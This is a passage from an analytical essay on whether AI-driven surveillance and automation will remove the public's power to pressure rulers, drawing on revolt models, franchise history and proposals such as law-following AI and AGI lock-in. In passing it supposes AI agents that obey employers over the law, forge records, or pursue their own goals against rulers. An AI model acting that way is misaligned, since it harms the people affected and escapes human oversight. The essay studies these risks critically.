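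In December 2026, police forces still relied on officers to make arrests and break up crowds. AI played a much larger role in helping police decide whom to arrest.

### Organising out of sight

East Germany tried to know everything about its 16 million people, which took an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers, together roughly one person in sixty. Even so, they collected far more than anyone could read. The Stasi knew who the leading dissidents were, but when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces let them pass. Information alone did not save the government, because nobody with authority was ready to order a massacre.

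AI removes the need for most of the people who watch and read for the state. In Russia, according to The Insider, an investigative news outlet, software now turns intercepted phone calls into text for the authorities to analyse immediately. They can also compare a phone's location with footage from street cameras that recognise people by their faces, silhouettes and movements. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a Chinese police platform that reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and checks continuously for behaviour that might signal unrest. Officials sometimes act on its results even when these are uncertain. The paper also recounts a case in which OpenAI closed accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users' promotional material explained how the tool's output could reach Chinese embassies and intelligence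 agents who were watching protests abroad.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of what such tools achieve. It combines news-based records of protests, public demands and threats in Chinese prefectures with local governments' contracts for face recognition. In the three months after unrest, the police bought more face recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

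Showing that the technology prevented unrest is harder, because the places that bought the most of it also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather, which local police can't control. Some weather conditions make local unrest more likely on days when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. If face recognition works, such days should bring less unrest where the police have more of the technology. They compared prefectures whose holdings differed by one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap.

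| What the prefecture had more of | Effect on the unrest that favourable weather produced |
|---|---|
| Face recognition bought by the police | Down by about a quarter |
| Police face recognition together with cameras | Down by half or more |
| Cameras without face recognition | No clear reduction |
| AI bought by other government departments | No clear reduction |

The bottom two rows make it less likely that the results just reflect richer or better-run local governments. But the estimate in the first row is only marginally statistically significant in its simplest version, and purchases are an imperfect guide to how the police used the software. In average weather, places with a lot of both cameras and face recognition had more unrest than others, presumably because unrest had prompted them to buy the technology. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its political stability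 mainly to AI.

Their study measures how easily a small protest starts, and is less informative about what happens when anger is widespread. In late November 2022, people in Shanghai, Beijing and many other Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid lockdowns, despite some of the densest surveillance in the world. The police used phone data and cameras to trace protesters, and the streets were soon quiet. But within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The protests weren't the only reason, since the virus was already spreading and the lockdowns were damaging the economy.

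Surveillance can also lead a government to offer its people less. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators hand out benefits to everyone partly because they can't tell who is disloyal. Once they can identify serious opponents, arresting them costs less than giving everyone benefits. Xu compared Chinese counties as they adopted digital surveillance systems and found that arrests of activists rose while spending on public goods fell.

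Democracies use similar tools. Police in India have sent vans with all-round cameras and face recognition to scan demonstrations, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*. Opponents have asked the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court to declare this unconstitutional and order the data destroyed. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, reports that in July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the use of face recognition in Moscow had violated the rights of a man who had protested alone. Police had traced him through social media and cameras in the metro. The ruling made little difference in Russia, which had already left the court's jurisdiction.

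*When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) found that people in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia still protested, but they hid their faces, took more care with their phones and gathered in smaller, scattered groups. Those with more to lose were less likely to come. Protest survives this way, but it may be less threatening. The crowds that have frightened rulers were large and included people with jobs and reputations, whom soldiers would hesitate to shoot.

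### Could all four disappear?

Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less to fear from strikes. It can then spend that money on automated security, which makes protest harder and the demands of people who have lost their jobs easier to ignore. Nobody has to plan this, because companies adopt AI when their competitors do, and governments adopt it because rival states might get ahead. Voting could continue, but politicians would have less reason to care about the result.

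Carvalho describes a similar break in the "mutual dependency" of owners and workers, and imagines an elite that withdraws into isolated households and sees no use for everyone else. He considers this catastrophe unlikely but worth attention.

Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion but doubts that fear of revolt did much to create democracy. His main evidence is that countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people, and the rebels still needed NATO's air force to bring down Gaddafi. In his view, elites shared power mainly because they needed mass armies and an educated workforce, and because economic growth gave them less to lose from democracy.

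Gun ownership is a poor test of the threat. Hardly any of the crowds in Petrograd, the strikers in Berlin or the farm labourers of Kent owned a gun. They were dangerous because there were many of them and others might join in. Von Knebel also acknowledges the counterargument that a revolt only has to be expensive to put down, even if the government is sure to win. But if he is right about armies and schools, the outlook for popular power is no better, because he expects AI to replace soldiers and skilled workers.

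Oil states offer a partial preview, because their rulers need few workers and little tax. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil income per person and have each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Drago and Laine adopt the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's explanation that rulers spent the money on their people where they faced a credible threat of revolt. So the threat of revolt may still protect people who have no economic leverage. But Drago and Laine don't expect revolt to protect anyone from a state with advanced AI, because such a state could spot nearly every serious threat early and use cheap autonomous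 drones against the rest.

### How people might stay dangerous

Holding a hostile country is harder than defeating its army. American forces defeated the Iraqi army in three weeks in 2003, then spent years losing troops to roadside bombs. Drones can find and kill insurgents, but they can't make people go to work, pay taxes or report a neighbour who is hiding explosives. A government that wants these things still needs some cooperation, and machines are no better than soldiers at persuading people that the government is legitimate.

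This reply is strong as long as the rulers want something from the population. If their income came from mines, power stations and data centres that ran without local workers, they could guard those sites and leave everyone else alone. They could also drive people out, as Bhutan's government did to many of its Nepali-speaking citizens without AI.

Even then, the sites would be vulnerable. From 2006 armed groups in the Niger Delta blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, and Nigeria's oil output fell sharply. The government lived on oil money, not on taxes from people in the Delta, but it could not protect thousands of kilometres of pipe. In 2009 it offered the fighters an amnesty and monthly payments. The attacks had forced a concession, but the money went to the fighters and not to the villages whose water the oil had polluted.

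Cheap weapons could make attacks of this kind easier. Von Knebel cites a prediction that armed groups outside governments will have fully autonomous weapons within two decades, which might give elites a reason to appease the public again. But weapons that anyone can buy still tend to favour the side with more money. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government used small commercial drones to help capture a string of army posts in late 2023. The army then acquired large numbers of drones and jamming equipment, and by 2025 it was retaking territory.

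Another problem with relying on drones or cyberattacks is that they give power to whoever is willing to use them, which might be a dozen people with a cause nobody else supports. A government facing saboteurs has strong reason to watch the public more closely. It has much less reason to give the public a vote, because the saboteurs don't represent the public and might carry on anyway. The reformers of 1832, by contrast, could offer to calm the crowds if Parliament passed the bill.

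Job losses from AI may produce a threat of the older kind. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the Swing riots of 1830 were more likely in parishes that had adopted threshing machines. Carvalho attributes the welfare states of rich countries to the upheaval of industrialization and the fear of socialist revolution. AI could put a far wider range of people out of work, including lawyers, programmers and civil servants who know how to organise and whom police officers might see as people like themselves. They would be protesting while soldiers and police were still human.

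How much that helps them depends on the order in which AI removes the four sources of power. If it took people's jobs first, many of them would have a reason to revolt before the government could rely on machines to stop them. By December 2026, AI had gone furthest in surveillance. People who lose their work to AI in the next few years would still face human police, but those police could already identify many of them from a photograph of the crowd.

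## What does the theory predict when the threat is gone?

People who lose their jobs to AI while the police are still human keep some power to frighten a government. The worked example from Acemoglu and Robinson's original model can show what the rich would concede as that power shrinks and after it is gone.

### From a weak threat to none

In the example, a poor person who gets nothing from the rich has a lifetime income worth 2.5. A revolt leaves a share μ of the capital for the poor to divide, and the earlier calculations set μ at 0.4. If μ is lower, the poor gain less by revolting, so the rich can offer less to prevent a revolt.

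| Share of capital that survives a revolt (μ) | Value of a revolt to a poor person | What keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.00 | Payments, if at least 81% of periods are dangerous; otherwise the vote may be needed |
| 0.30 | 3.75 | Payments, if at least 35% are dangerous; otherwise the vote may be needed |
| 0.25 | 3.13 | Payments, if at least 12% are dangerous; otherwise the vote may be needed |
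| 0.22 | 2.75 | One payment |
| 0.20 or less | 2.50 or less | Nothing |

A single payment at the top tax rate brings a poor person's lifetime total to 2.8, which equals the value of a revolt when μ is 0.224. Below that figure, the rich can buy peace with one payment, even if everyone knows they will never pay again. When μ is 0.22, a one-period tax of one third is enough. It costs each rich person 1, compared with 12 under democracy. When μ is 0.2 or below, the rich need not pay at all, however badly the poor need the money, because the poor already own a fifth of the capital and would gain nothing from a revolt that left only a fifth standing.

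A rare threat has a very different effect from no threat. Suppose μ stays at 0.4 and the chance of danger in any period, q, is 0.01. The poor wait a hundred periods on average for danger, but they win the vote when it comes. If q is zero, they never win it. As threats become rarer, the poor win more from each one, but their prospects get steadily worse. Before they know whether the present period is dangerous, their expected lifetime income is worth 4.08 if q is 0.1, 2.78 if q is 0.01 and 2.50 if q is zero.

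AI could make a revolt more attractive as well as less likely to succeed. Suppose failed rebels lose everything and a successful revolt leaves 40% of the capital. In the original example, the poor would then revolt only if they had a better than even chance of winning. Capital in this model includes skills. If AI made most people's skills worthless, so that each poor person owned 0.05 instead of 0.25 and the rich owned the rest, a one in ten chance would be enough. Mass unemployment would give people less to lose, so rulers would be safe only if automated policing reduced the chance of a successful revolt faster than unemployment reduced the chance people needed to risk one.

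### When rulers can fight back

In the original model, the rich elite cannot put down a revolt. *Democratization or repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), a shorter paper from the same year, lets them choose between repression, full democracy and a limited concession, such as votes for the middle class only. The elite can be one of three types. A tough elite can crush a revolt at no cost, a flexible one can crush it at some cost, and a weak one cannot crush it. If the poor know which type they face, the tough elite concedes nothing, the flexible one makes the limited concession and the weak one grants full democracy. Rulers with a reliable automated police force would be a tough elite.

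Usually the poor can't tell whether the elite is weak, so a small concession is risky because it may look like weakness. Suppose a successful revolt would gain the poor 10, a failed one would lose them 5, and the limited concession is worth 4. They will revolt after a concession if they think the chance that the elite is weak is above 60%. A flexible elite that expects them to think so will avoid limited concessions, and either use force or give them full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Argentina's elite moved straight to full democracy in 1912, when it could have admitted only the middle class. They also cite Tocqueville's view that Louis XVI made a mistake by summoning the Estates-General, France's old national assembly, in 1789, because this exposed the weakness of his regime. The controllers of AI could have the same problem while outsiders were still unsure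 how well automated policing worked.

The paper also finds that repression is more likely where inequality is higher, because democracy then costs the rich more. Its cost of repression is a fixed amount for each type of elite, so a made-up cost is needed to show how cheap force would have to be in the worked example. Suppose the rich can defeat any revolt, but each crackdown permanently destroys some share of their capital. If one period in five is dangerous, they do better by cracking down every time than by granting the vote, as long as each crackdown destroys less than about 13% of what they own. The general cutoff is

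0.3 / (1 + 6.3q),

which is 18% when q is 0.1 and approaches 30% as threats become very rare. Rulers who expect to use force only once can afford an expensive crackdown. A rare threat therefore wins the vote only from rulers for whom force is very costly or impossible.

The cost of force could also be a risk of mutiny. In this calculation, a 13% chance that the soldiers change sides and the elite loses everything is as bad as the certain loss of 13% of its capital. The tsar's ministers had good reason to worry about such a risk in February 1917. Rulers with obedient machines would have much less reason to worry. Once the cost of force is close to zero, they grant nothing, even if the poor have a great deal to gain from a revolt.

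### Did earlier concessions survive?

The original model also assumes that the rich can never take back the vote, but some elites have done so once the danger passed.

The French revolution of February 1848 led to votes for nearly all adult men. In June the army crushed a workers' rising in Paris, and by 1850 conservatives had a secure majority in the National Assembly, although socialists were winning by-elections. That May the government proposed a new electoral law that did not mention workers but required voters to prove, with tax receipts, that they had lived in one place for three years. The same month, The Spectator, a London weekly, pointed out that urban workers in France moved often and that the bill would disfranchise a very large number of Republicans.

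Bateman's *Democratic Exclusion* (2013) counts 2,963,734 men who lost the vote, or 30% of the electorate. Llavador and Oxoby put the number at 2.8 million. Paris lost 57% of its voters and the industrial city of Lille lost 80%.

The president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, asked the Assembly in November 1851 to restore the vote to all men, and it refused by 355 votes to 348. On 2 December he seized power. He brought back a broad male franchise but made sure it could not remove him. According to Bateman, the government of his Second Empire redrew the constituencies every five years to help its official candidates, paid their campaign expenses and suppressed their opponents in various ways.

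In the American South, the reversal lasted much longer. After the Civil War, Congress required the defeated states to let Black men vote, and federal troops gave them some protection. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. White Democrats answered with violence and fraud, and in 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Republican governments in the South. From 1890 Southern states introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race, and the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's version in 1898. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900. The amendment remained in force throughout, but most Black southerners could not vote until after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

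Britain is the main example of reforms that lasted. Parliament never reversed the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867, 1884 or 1918. But it did take votes away in Ireland in 1829. Irish Catholics, led by Daniel O'Connell, had persuaded Wellington's government that it risked civil war if it went on excluding them from Parliament. The government let Catholics sit there, and at the same time raised the property qualification for voting in the Irish counties from 40 shillings to £10. This cut the number of county voters from about 216,000 to about 37,000 and took the vote from most of the small farmers who had elected O'Connell. *Redefining the Nation*, a study of citizenship and democratization, argues that worries about Irish voters then held back the wider British franchise for decades.

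The later British Acts were probably safer because each one changed the electorate that chose the next Parliament. Any MP who wanted to repeal the Act of 1867 would have had to win his seat from an electorate that included the people it had enfranchised. Parliament also gave trade unions legal protection in 1871, introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and legalised peaceful picketing in 1875. So by the time the alarm over Hyde Park had faded, working men were better organised than before. We therefore can't learn from Britain how long the vote would survive if voters had no other power.

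### Formal and actual power

Black southerners still had formal power after 1877, but they had lost the soldiers who enforced it. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how an elite can use actual power to cancel a change in formal power.

In every period the elite and the citizens compete for control. The winner decides how the economy works (for example, whether landowners can hold wages down) and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. The elite's strength depends on what its members spend on bribes, parties and armed gangs. The citizens can spend too, but most of their strength comes from other sources. They sometimes manage to organise, which the model treats as partly luck, and in a democracy the law gives them a fixed advantage.

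Each member of the elite has more reason to spend on political control because the gains are split among fewer people. Suppose ten landowners employ a thousand workers who each earn 1 a year, and political control would let the landowners cut wages by half. Each worker would lose 0.5 and each landowner would gain 50. A landowner can easily justify paying for a private militia, while a worker has little reason to help stop it.

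Democracy gives the citizens an advantage, so the elite spends more to overcome that advantage. Under some conditions the extra spending cancels the reform completely, and landowners get their way as often as before. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe a *captured democracy*, in which elections continue but the economy still works as the elite wishes. Their main example is the South, where planters lost their slaves but kept large plantations and cheap labour by using violence, taking away workers' vote and making it hard for them to leave.

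Making democracy slightly stronger can even increase the elite's dominance, because the elite then has more to lose in future and spends more to prevent that loss. But if democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, it can become permanent. A reform is also safer if the elite would gain little from undoing it, for instance because workers can easily move to another employer.

France in the 1870s fits this account fairly well. In 1871, after Bonaparte's empire collapsed, voters elected a conservative Assembly. Many of its members disliked universal male suffrage, but the Assembly kept it. According to Bateman, it created a second chamber chosen largely by local councillors and returned to single-member constituencies, which the monarchists preferred. *Redefining the Nation* attributes this restraint to the belief, widely shared by then, that citizenship alone made a man part of the political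 community, which left the right with few ways to exclude anyone. Such a belief can protect people who can no longer threaten their rulers, but only if it includes them. Under an 1865 law, Algerian Muslims were French nationals but could become citizens only by giving up Muslim civil law, so nearly all of them remained without a vote.

Advanced AI would change almost every part of this competition in the elite's favour. Surveillance would make it harder for citizens to organise, and automated propaganda, lobbying and security would let the elite achieve more with the same money. Citizens would still have the legal advantage that democracy gives them, but it would help them only if the people who count the votes and command the police respect the result.

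### The bargain available now

The theory gives people a reason to bargain before they lose their leverage, and it might also give the rich a reason to listen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He expects AI to create extreme inequality, with personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars, and thinks this morally justifies heavier taxes. He also tells billionaires that supporting a well-designed tax is in their own interest, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

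In the same essay, Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. He thinks the social contract behind democracy may stop working if people lose that economic leverage, and he worries that this is already starting to happen. A billionaire who believed this could decide to stall on reform, since on this view the mob will be a threat for only a few more years.

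In the worked example, a permanent tax of one third, which can stand for the good tax, costs each rich person 10 over a lifetime. The top rate of 40%, standing for the mob's tax, would cost 12 if it lasted forever, but only 4.9 if the public lost its leverage after five periods and the rich then abolished the tax. Amodei's practical argument should therefore persuade this billionaire only if a bad tax would outlast the public's power to defend it. If he could drop either tax later, he might well support the good tax, but it would then give the public no lasting protection.

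If this is the public's last chance to threaten revolt, a single payment is not enough to prevent one, so the rich have to offer something that lasts. A permanent right to vote would be enough, but if the chance that the rich will take it back for good is more than about 2.2% in each period, it is worth less to the public than a revolt. The public should therefore win the most with its last threat, but only if the rich can make a promise that will hold once the threat is gone. If they can't, the model predicts that they will either repress the public or face a revolution.

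In a later essay from 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says there is a window for new laws. He argues that policymakers are unusually open to them because they have seen evidence of AI's risks and early signs of its economic effects, and because of a strong public backlash. He regards the backlash as democratic accountability working properly, though he fears that it could turn into "formless anger and violence". His earlier claim about economic leverage implies that the window might close because people are losing their power, though he doesn't say so in this essay.

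Amodei proposes long-term income support for a large part of the workforce if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. This could be a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, or accounts that give everyone a stake in capital. A government income is the kind of promise that, in the model, rulers may break once the threat of unrest has passed. Capital accounts look more like the land reforms in Taiwan and South Korea, which lasted partly because families lived on the land. But a share in an AI company is only an entry in a register, and whoever controls the register could cancel it much more easily than evict a million farmers.

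Private promises are weaker still. Amodei reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They may well do so, but the people they mean to help could not force them to.

### What could hold a promise in place?

Laws restrain rulers when enough people would refuse to help break them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry about AI agents doing the work of soldiers, police and officials. They call agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to their employers and obey the law only when breaking it would get those employers into trouble. Such agents need not fear prison or lawsuits themselves, so using them in place of people would remove a check on rulers.

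They give the example of a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. In the United States today, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the staff acted in good faith, and in some states the government is immune.

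O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly, and that governments should use agents in sensitive roles only if they reliably refuse illegal orders. They think this is feasible because current systems can read statutes and reason about them, something earlier proposals for law-abiding machines assumed was impossible. They have some doubts about banning governments from using AI agents altogether, because citizens would lose the benefits of better services.

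Machines that follow the law could preserve something like the refusal of the German central bank's staff to pay Kapp in 1920. They would help most against a coup, where the orders are plainly illegal, and much less against rulers who change the law first. An elected Assembly passed the French law of 1850, and a law-following machine in charge of the electoral rolls would have struck off nearly three million names. The Southern states also changed the law, and a machine that followed the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution would have enforced Mississippi's literacy test. The protection therefore depends on the rules that are hardest to change and on the judges who interpret them.

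Existing law also has gaps, because legislators wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them at great speed or scale. Amodei gives the example of data that Americans share with private companies. The government can legally buy this data and analyse it in bulk, and AI could use it to work out intimate details of everyone's life. A law-following AI could do that without breaking any rule. Many questions about law-following AI are still unsettled. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not present their ideas as a consensus.

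Dividing control of AI would make it harder for any one group to break a promise. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He suggests that judges or a legal panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home. He also wants more separation of power inside AI companies, and cites the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments divide this power, but his proposals would limit companies too.

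Divided control has a mixed record of protecting people without power. French men got their votes back partly because President Bonaparte was at odds with the Assembly, but he took up their cause for his own advantage and kept the real power. Federal politicians protected Black voters in the South for about a decade and then largely gave up. In both cases, people without power depended on someone inside the system who gained from helping them. If the groups that jointly control AI agreed that the public's share was too expensive, they could abolish it together.

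The most ambitious idea is to build AI systems to keep the promise. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that this could solve commitment problems. Groups that disagree could design systems to carry out a compromise, then give them enough military power to enforce it. The systems would not forget the terms or become less committed to them. Copies in many places would guard against accidents. In a hard case, the institution enforcing the compromise could ask a fresh copy of the original system, unchanged by later experience, what the agreement required.

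Such an agreement could leave the outcome open. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility of an institution that resists all change except through a few processes its founders approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. One of its examples of a goal that AI could preserve is that people should make civilisation's future decisions democratically. A promise like that might protect the vote long after ordinary voters could no longer defend it.

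One danger of the idea is that the same methods could preserve a dictatorship just as well. The idea also depends on building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is probably achievable with enough time and effort, but say nobody has done it yet. Amodei describes current systems as unpredictable and hard to control. Giving an army to an AI system that applied the agreement wrongly would be worse than having no agreement.

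The public would also need to be a party to the bargain, with experts it trusted able to inspect the systems. Otherwise the controllers could promise one thing and build another. *AGI and Lock-in* also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up such an institution and let it defend itself. The institution might begin with arrangements meant to last only a few decades and become more secure over time. Until it was secure, anyone who could retrain the systems or switch them off could undo the promise, and at the start those people would be the controllers.

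## Which motives for opening deliberation would remain?

Until such a promise was secure, everyone else would depend on what the controllers wanted to do anyway. Past rulers have shared power for several reasons besides fear of revolt, but nearly all of them were deciding about voting rights. Opening deliberation is different because the controllers would have to give people outside their group some influence over which values shape the future.

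### How deliberation differs from the vote

Granting deliberation could cost the people in control much less than granting democracy. In the worked example, democracy takes 12 of each rich person's 40, because the poor tax them in every period from then on. A discussion about what to do with distant galaxies need not reduce the controllers' comfort at all. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the people who make society's decisions after advanced AI to be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. They could satisfy every ordinary want and have nearly all their wealth left over. Votes for women are therefore a closer precedent than votes for poor men, because women's suffrage redistributed little money.

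Some controllers would still have a lot to lose by opening deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a person might want more and more galaxies for their own sake, like collector's items, or more and more shrines to himself. Dai, in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks power and status make up a huge part of human motivation, and one person can gain them only if another loses some. A controller devoted to a religion or an ideology would risk the cause he wanted power for, whereas a landowner in 1832 risked his rents.

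The cost also depends on whether anything has to wait while people deliberate. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, calculate that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 360 times larger in two centuries. A society that wanted to spend two hundred years preparing for such a change would have to hold it off by giving up even modest growth. The controllers, and everyone else, would lose far more than landowners lost through any Reform Act.

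People rarely riot for deliberation. The labourers who rioted in 1830 wanted wages, and the Reform League crowd that pushed over the Hyde Park railings wanted votes. It is hard to imagine a crowd doing the same for a debate about how many people should exist in the future. Many of those with the most at stake can't make demands at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by striking and protesting. Chickens can't do this, though humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day, and designers could make digital minds that never complain of servitude.

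This weakens the historical analogy, because rulers have usually shared power only after outsiders asked for it, as women did almost everywhere. It also means that losing the threat of revolt matters less here than it does for wages or votes. Fear of revolt was never likely to win this reform directly, and could only help by keeping in place governments that had to listen to the public about everything.

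Controllers can also easily listen without acting. Everyone can see when a government loses an election and stays in office, but controllers can praise the arguments a discussion produces and then ignore them. In 2019 President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' assembly on climate policy "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. He immediately rejected three, and his government weakened or dropped many others. The members later gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The history of the vote may therefore lead us to overestimate how hard deliberation is to start and how easily it becomes policy.

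### What each motive needs

| Motive | Rulers it may have moved | What must be true for it to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Better government | British reformers who wanted sewers and less corruption | Outsiders can find errors that hurt the controllers, and AI can't find them as well |
| Rivalry among controllers | Bismarck in 1867, Britain's Liberals in 1884 | Ordinary supporters help a controller beat his rivals |
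| Need for others' cooperation | Poland's Communists in 1989 | Outsiders can withhold something the controllers want |
| Principle | The king of Bhutan | Someone who thinks others are entitled to a say has power, and colleagues can't overrule him |
| Expecting to win the discussion | Taiwan's Kuomintang | Controllers believe that most outsiders agree with them or will come to |
| Mistakes | Franco, who chose Juan Carlos | Somebody can use the mistake before the controllers correct it |
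| Earlier promises | French conservatives who kept votes for all men in the 1870s | Breaking the promise costs the controllers more than keeping it |

The British elite had a selfish reason to want drains, because cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Mistakes about values need not spread this way. If a controller is wrong about how digital minds feel, only they suffer. Goldstein and Salib accept that voters will add less to the accuracy of decisions once everyone has excellent forecasts. They think democracy will matter more as a way to remove bad policies, since rulers who live much longer could keep such policies in place longer. But this benefit goes mostly to the ruled. A controller would share in it only if he expected his own errors to harm him eventually, which is more likely if he plans to live for thousands of years in the world he made.

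Goldstein and Salib also use *selectorate theory*, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. As in Lizzeri and Persico's model, favours work best when that number is small. A controller with obedient machines might need only a few supporters, and so would have little reason to find out what the public wants.

Rivalry brought new people into politics when the rivals settled their disputes by counting votes. If controllers compete through computing power, energy and automated weapons, a million more supporters who have none of these would help neither side. Controllers would look for allies who own chip factories and power stations. Rivalry would then open the discussion to other powerful people, and to the public only where elections still decided who held office.

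It is unclear whether anyone else would have something to withhold. Goldstein and Salib agree that elites would have "no special incentive" to redistribute if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but they doubt that it will. Cheap weapons might let ordinary people frighten the state more than they can now. If citizens owned the AI systems that did the work, a government that relied on taxing those systems would still depend on its citizens, who could refuse to pay or stop production. They add that voters can use taxation to shape who owns AI. Citizens' refusal would work only if the systems obeyed their owners even after the government told them to carry on, so the outcome again depends on who controls the machines.

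AI systems might themselves be able to withhold something rulers need. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with their own goals could have the same conflicts with rulers that the poor once had, and could press for a share of the wealth. If they succeeded, they would win a say for themselves, but humans would gain only if the agents cared about them or needed their support.

A controller who acts on principle may want to do whatever is best, or may believe that people have a right to take part in decisions that will govern them. Bhutan's king was of the second kind, since he insisted on elections that many of his subjects didn't want. A controller of the first kind might decide that a superintelligent adviser can tell him what is best, and that consulting eight billion people would add delay and confusion. Wanting to do what is best is therefore not enough to make him open deliberation,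 unless he also doubts that the adviser can replace the people.

AI would most strengthen the motive of expecting to win. The Kuomintang had to guess how voters would behave, while controllers with detailed data on everyone could forecast the result of a discussion and use very persuasive systems to shift it in their favor. They would have little to fear from letting people talk. But the more certain they were of winning, the less effect anyone else would have, and a discussion with a known result would fail the test of opening deliberation. The motive helps outsiders most when the controllers are overconfident. The Kuomintang lost Taiwan's presidency in 2000, twelve years after Chiang Ching-kuo died.

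That overlaps with mistakes, which probably or very probably contributed to most of the moves towards democracy that Treisman studied. AI might prevent some mistakes with better forecasts and cause new ones by putting rulers in unprecedented situations. Either way, most of the historical mistakes led rulers to lose power because other people could take advantage. Solidarity's landslide brought down Poland's government only after the Communists' allies changed sides, which obedient machines would not do. The mistake most likely to remain is choosing a successor who turns out to want reform. The successor might be an AI system. If a controller trained one to weigh everyone's interests and gave it authority, it might include people he had meant to keep out. A badly trained successor could just as easily exclude everyone, including the controller.

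A promise to deliberate should be easier to keep than a promise to pay. In the worked example, the rich cut the tax in quiet periods because each of them gains by doing so. A controller may save nothing by cancelling a discussion, so he has little reason to break his promise unless the discussion seems likely to go against him. An unenforced promise might therefore start the discussion without making anyone follow its conclusions.

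Rulers also like people to believe that they rule by right. A controller might open deliberation to encourage that belief, but a convincing imitation of deliberation would work just as well. Controllers who doubted their own moral views would have the most direct reason to ask other people, but Dai thinks humans are badly overconfident about their competence in philosophy.

### A single secure controller

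If one person controlled all the most capable AI and had no rival, he wouldn't need allies, nobody could hold him to a promise, and no opponent could exploit his mistakes. His main remaining motives for opening deliberation would be principle and the expectation of winning, along with the hope of learning from other people.

He would also have little to gain from an exchange with others. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes people who want everyday things, such as food and shelter, and private projects that nobody else values, such as digital copies of themselves. They also care very slightly about *moral public goods*, which many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as flourishing new civilisations. In the example, each person values a dollar spent on private projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on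 moral public goods, and there is $100 trillion to spend in total.

| Who decides | Everyday things | Private projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly all of it | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Suppose each person values a dollar spent on himself five billion times as much as a dollar spent on shared goods. If ten billion people agree to contribute together, each dollar a person gives up puts ten billion dollars into shared goods, so he gains by agreeing. A single controller gets no such multiplication, because all the money is already his. He might care about shared goods exactly as much as everyone else does and still spend nothing on them. He would then have little reason to ask people which shared goods they want.

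The result depends on how people's wants change as they get richer. Davidson and colleagues say that people today come fairly close to giving a fixed fraction of their money to shared goods, whatever the price. A single controller who did the same would fund some shared goods. As a rough guide to how much, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

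A more exotic argument applies even to a dictator. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* is the idea that a very large universe probably contains many beings who make decisions much as you do, so your choice is evidence of theirs. If he funds something they all value, he has reason to think they are funding it too, which also advances what he values. He would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice to act on this. He would also need to know what distant beings value, but he could ask his AI systems about that without consulting any living person.

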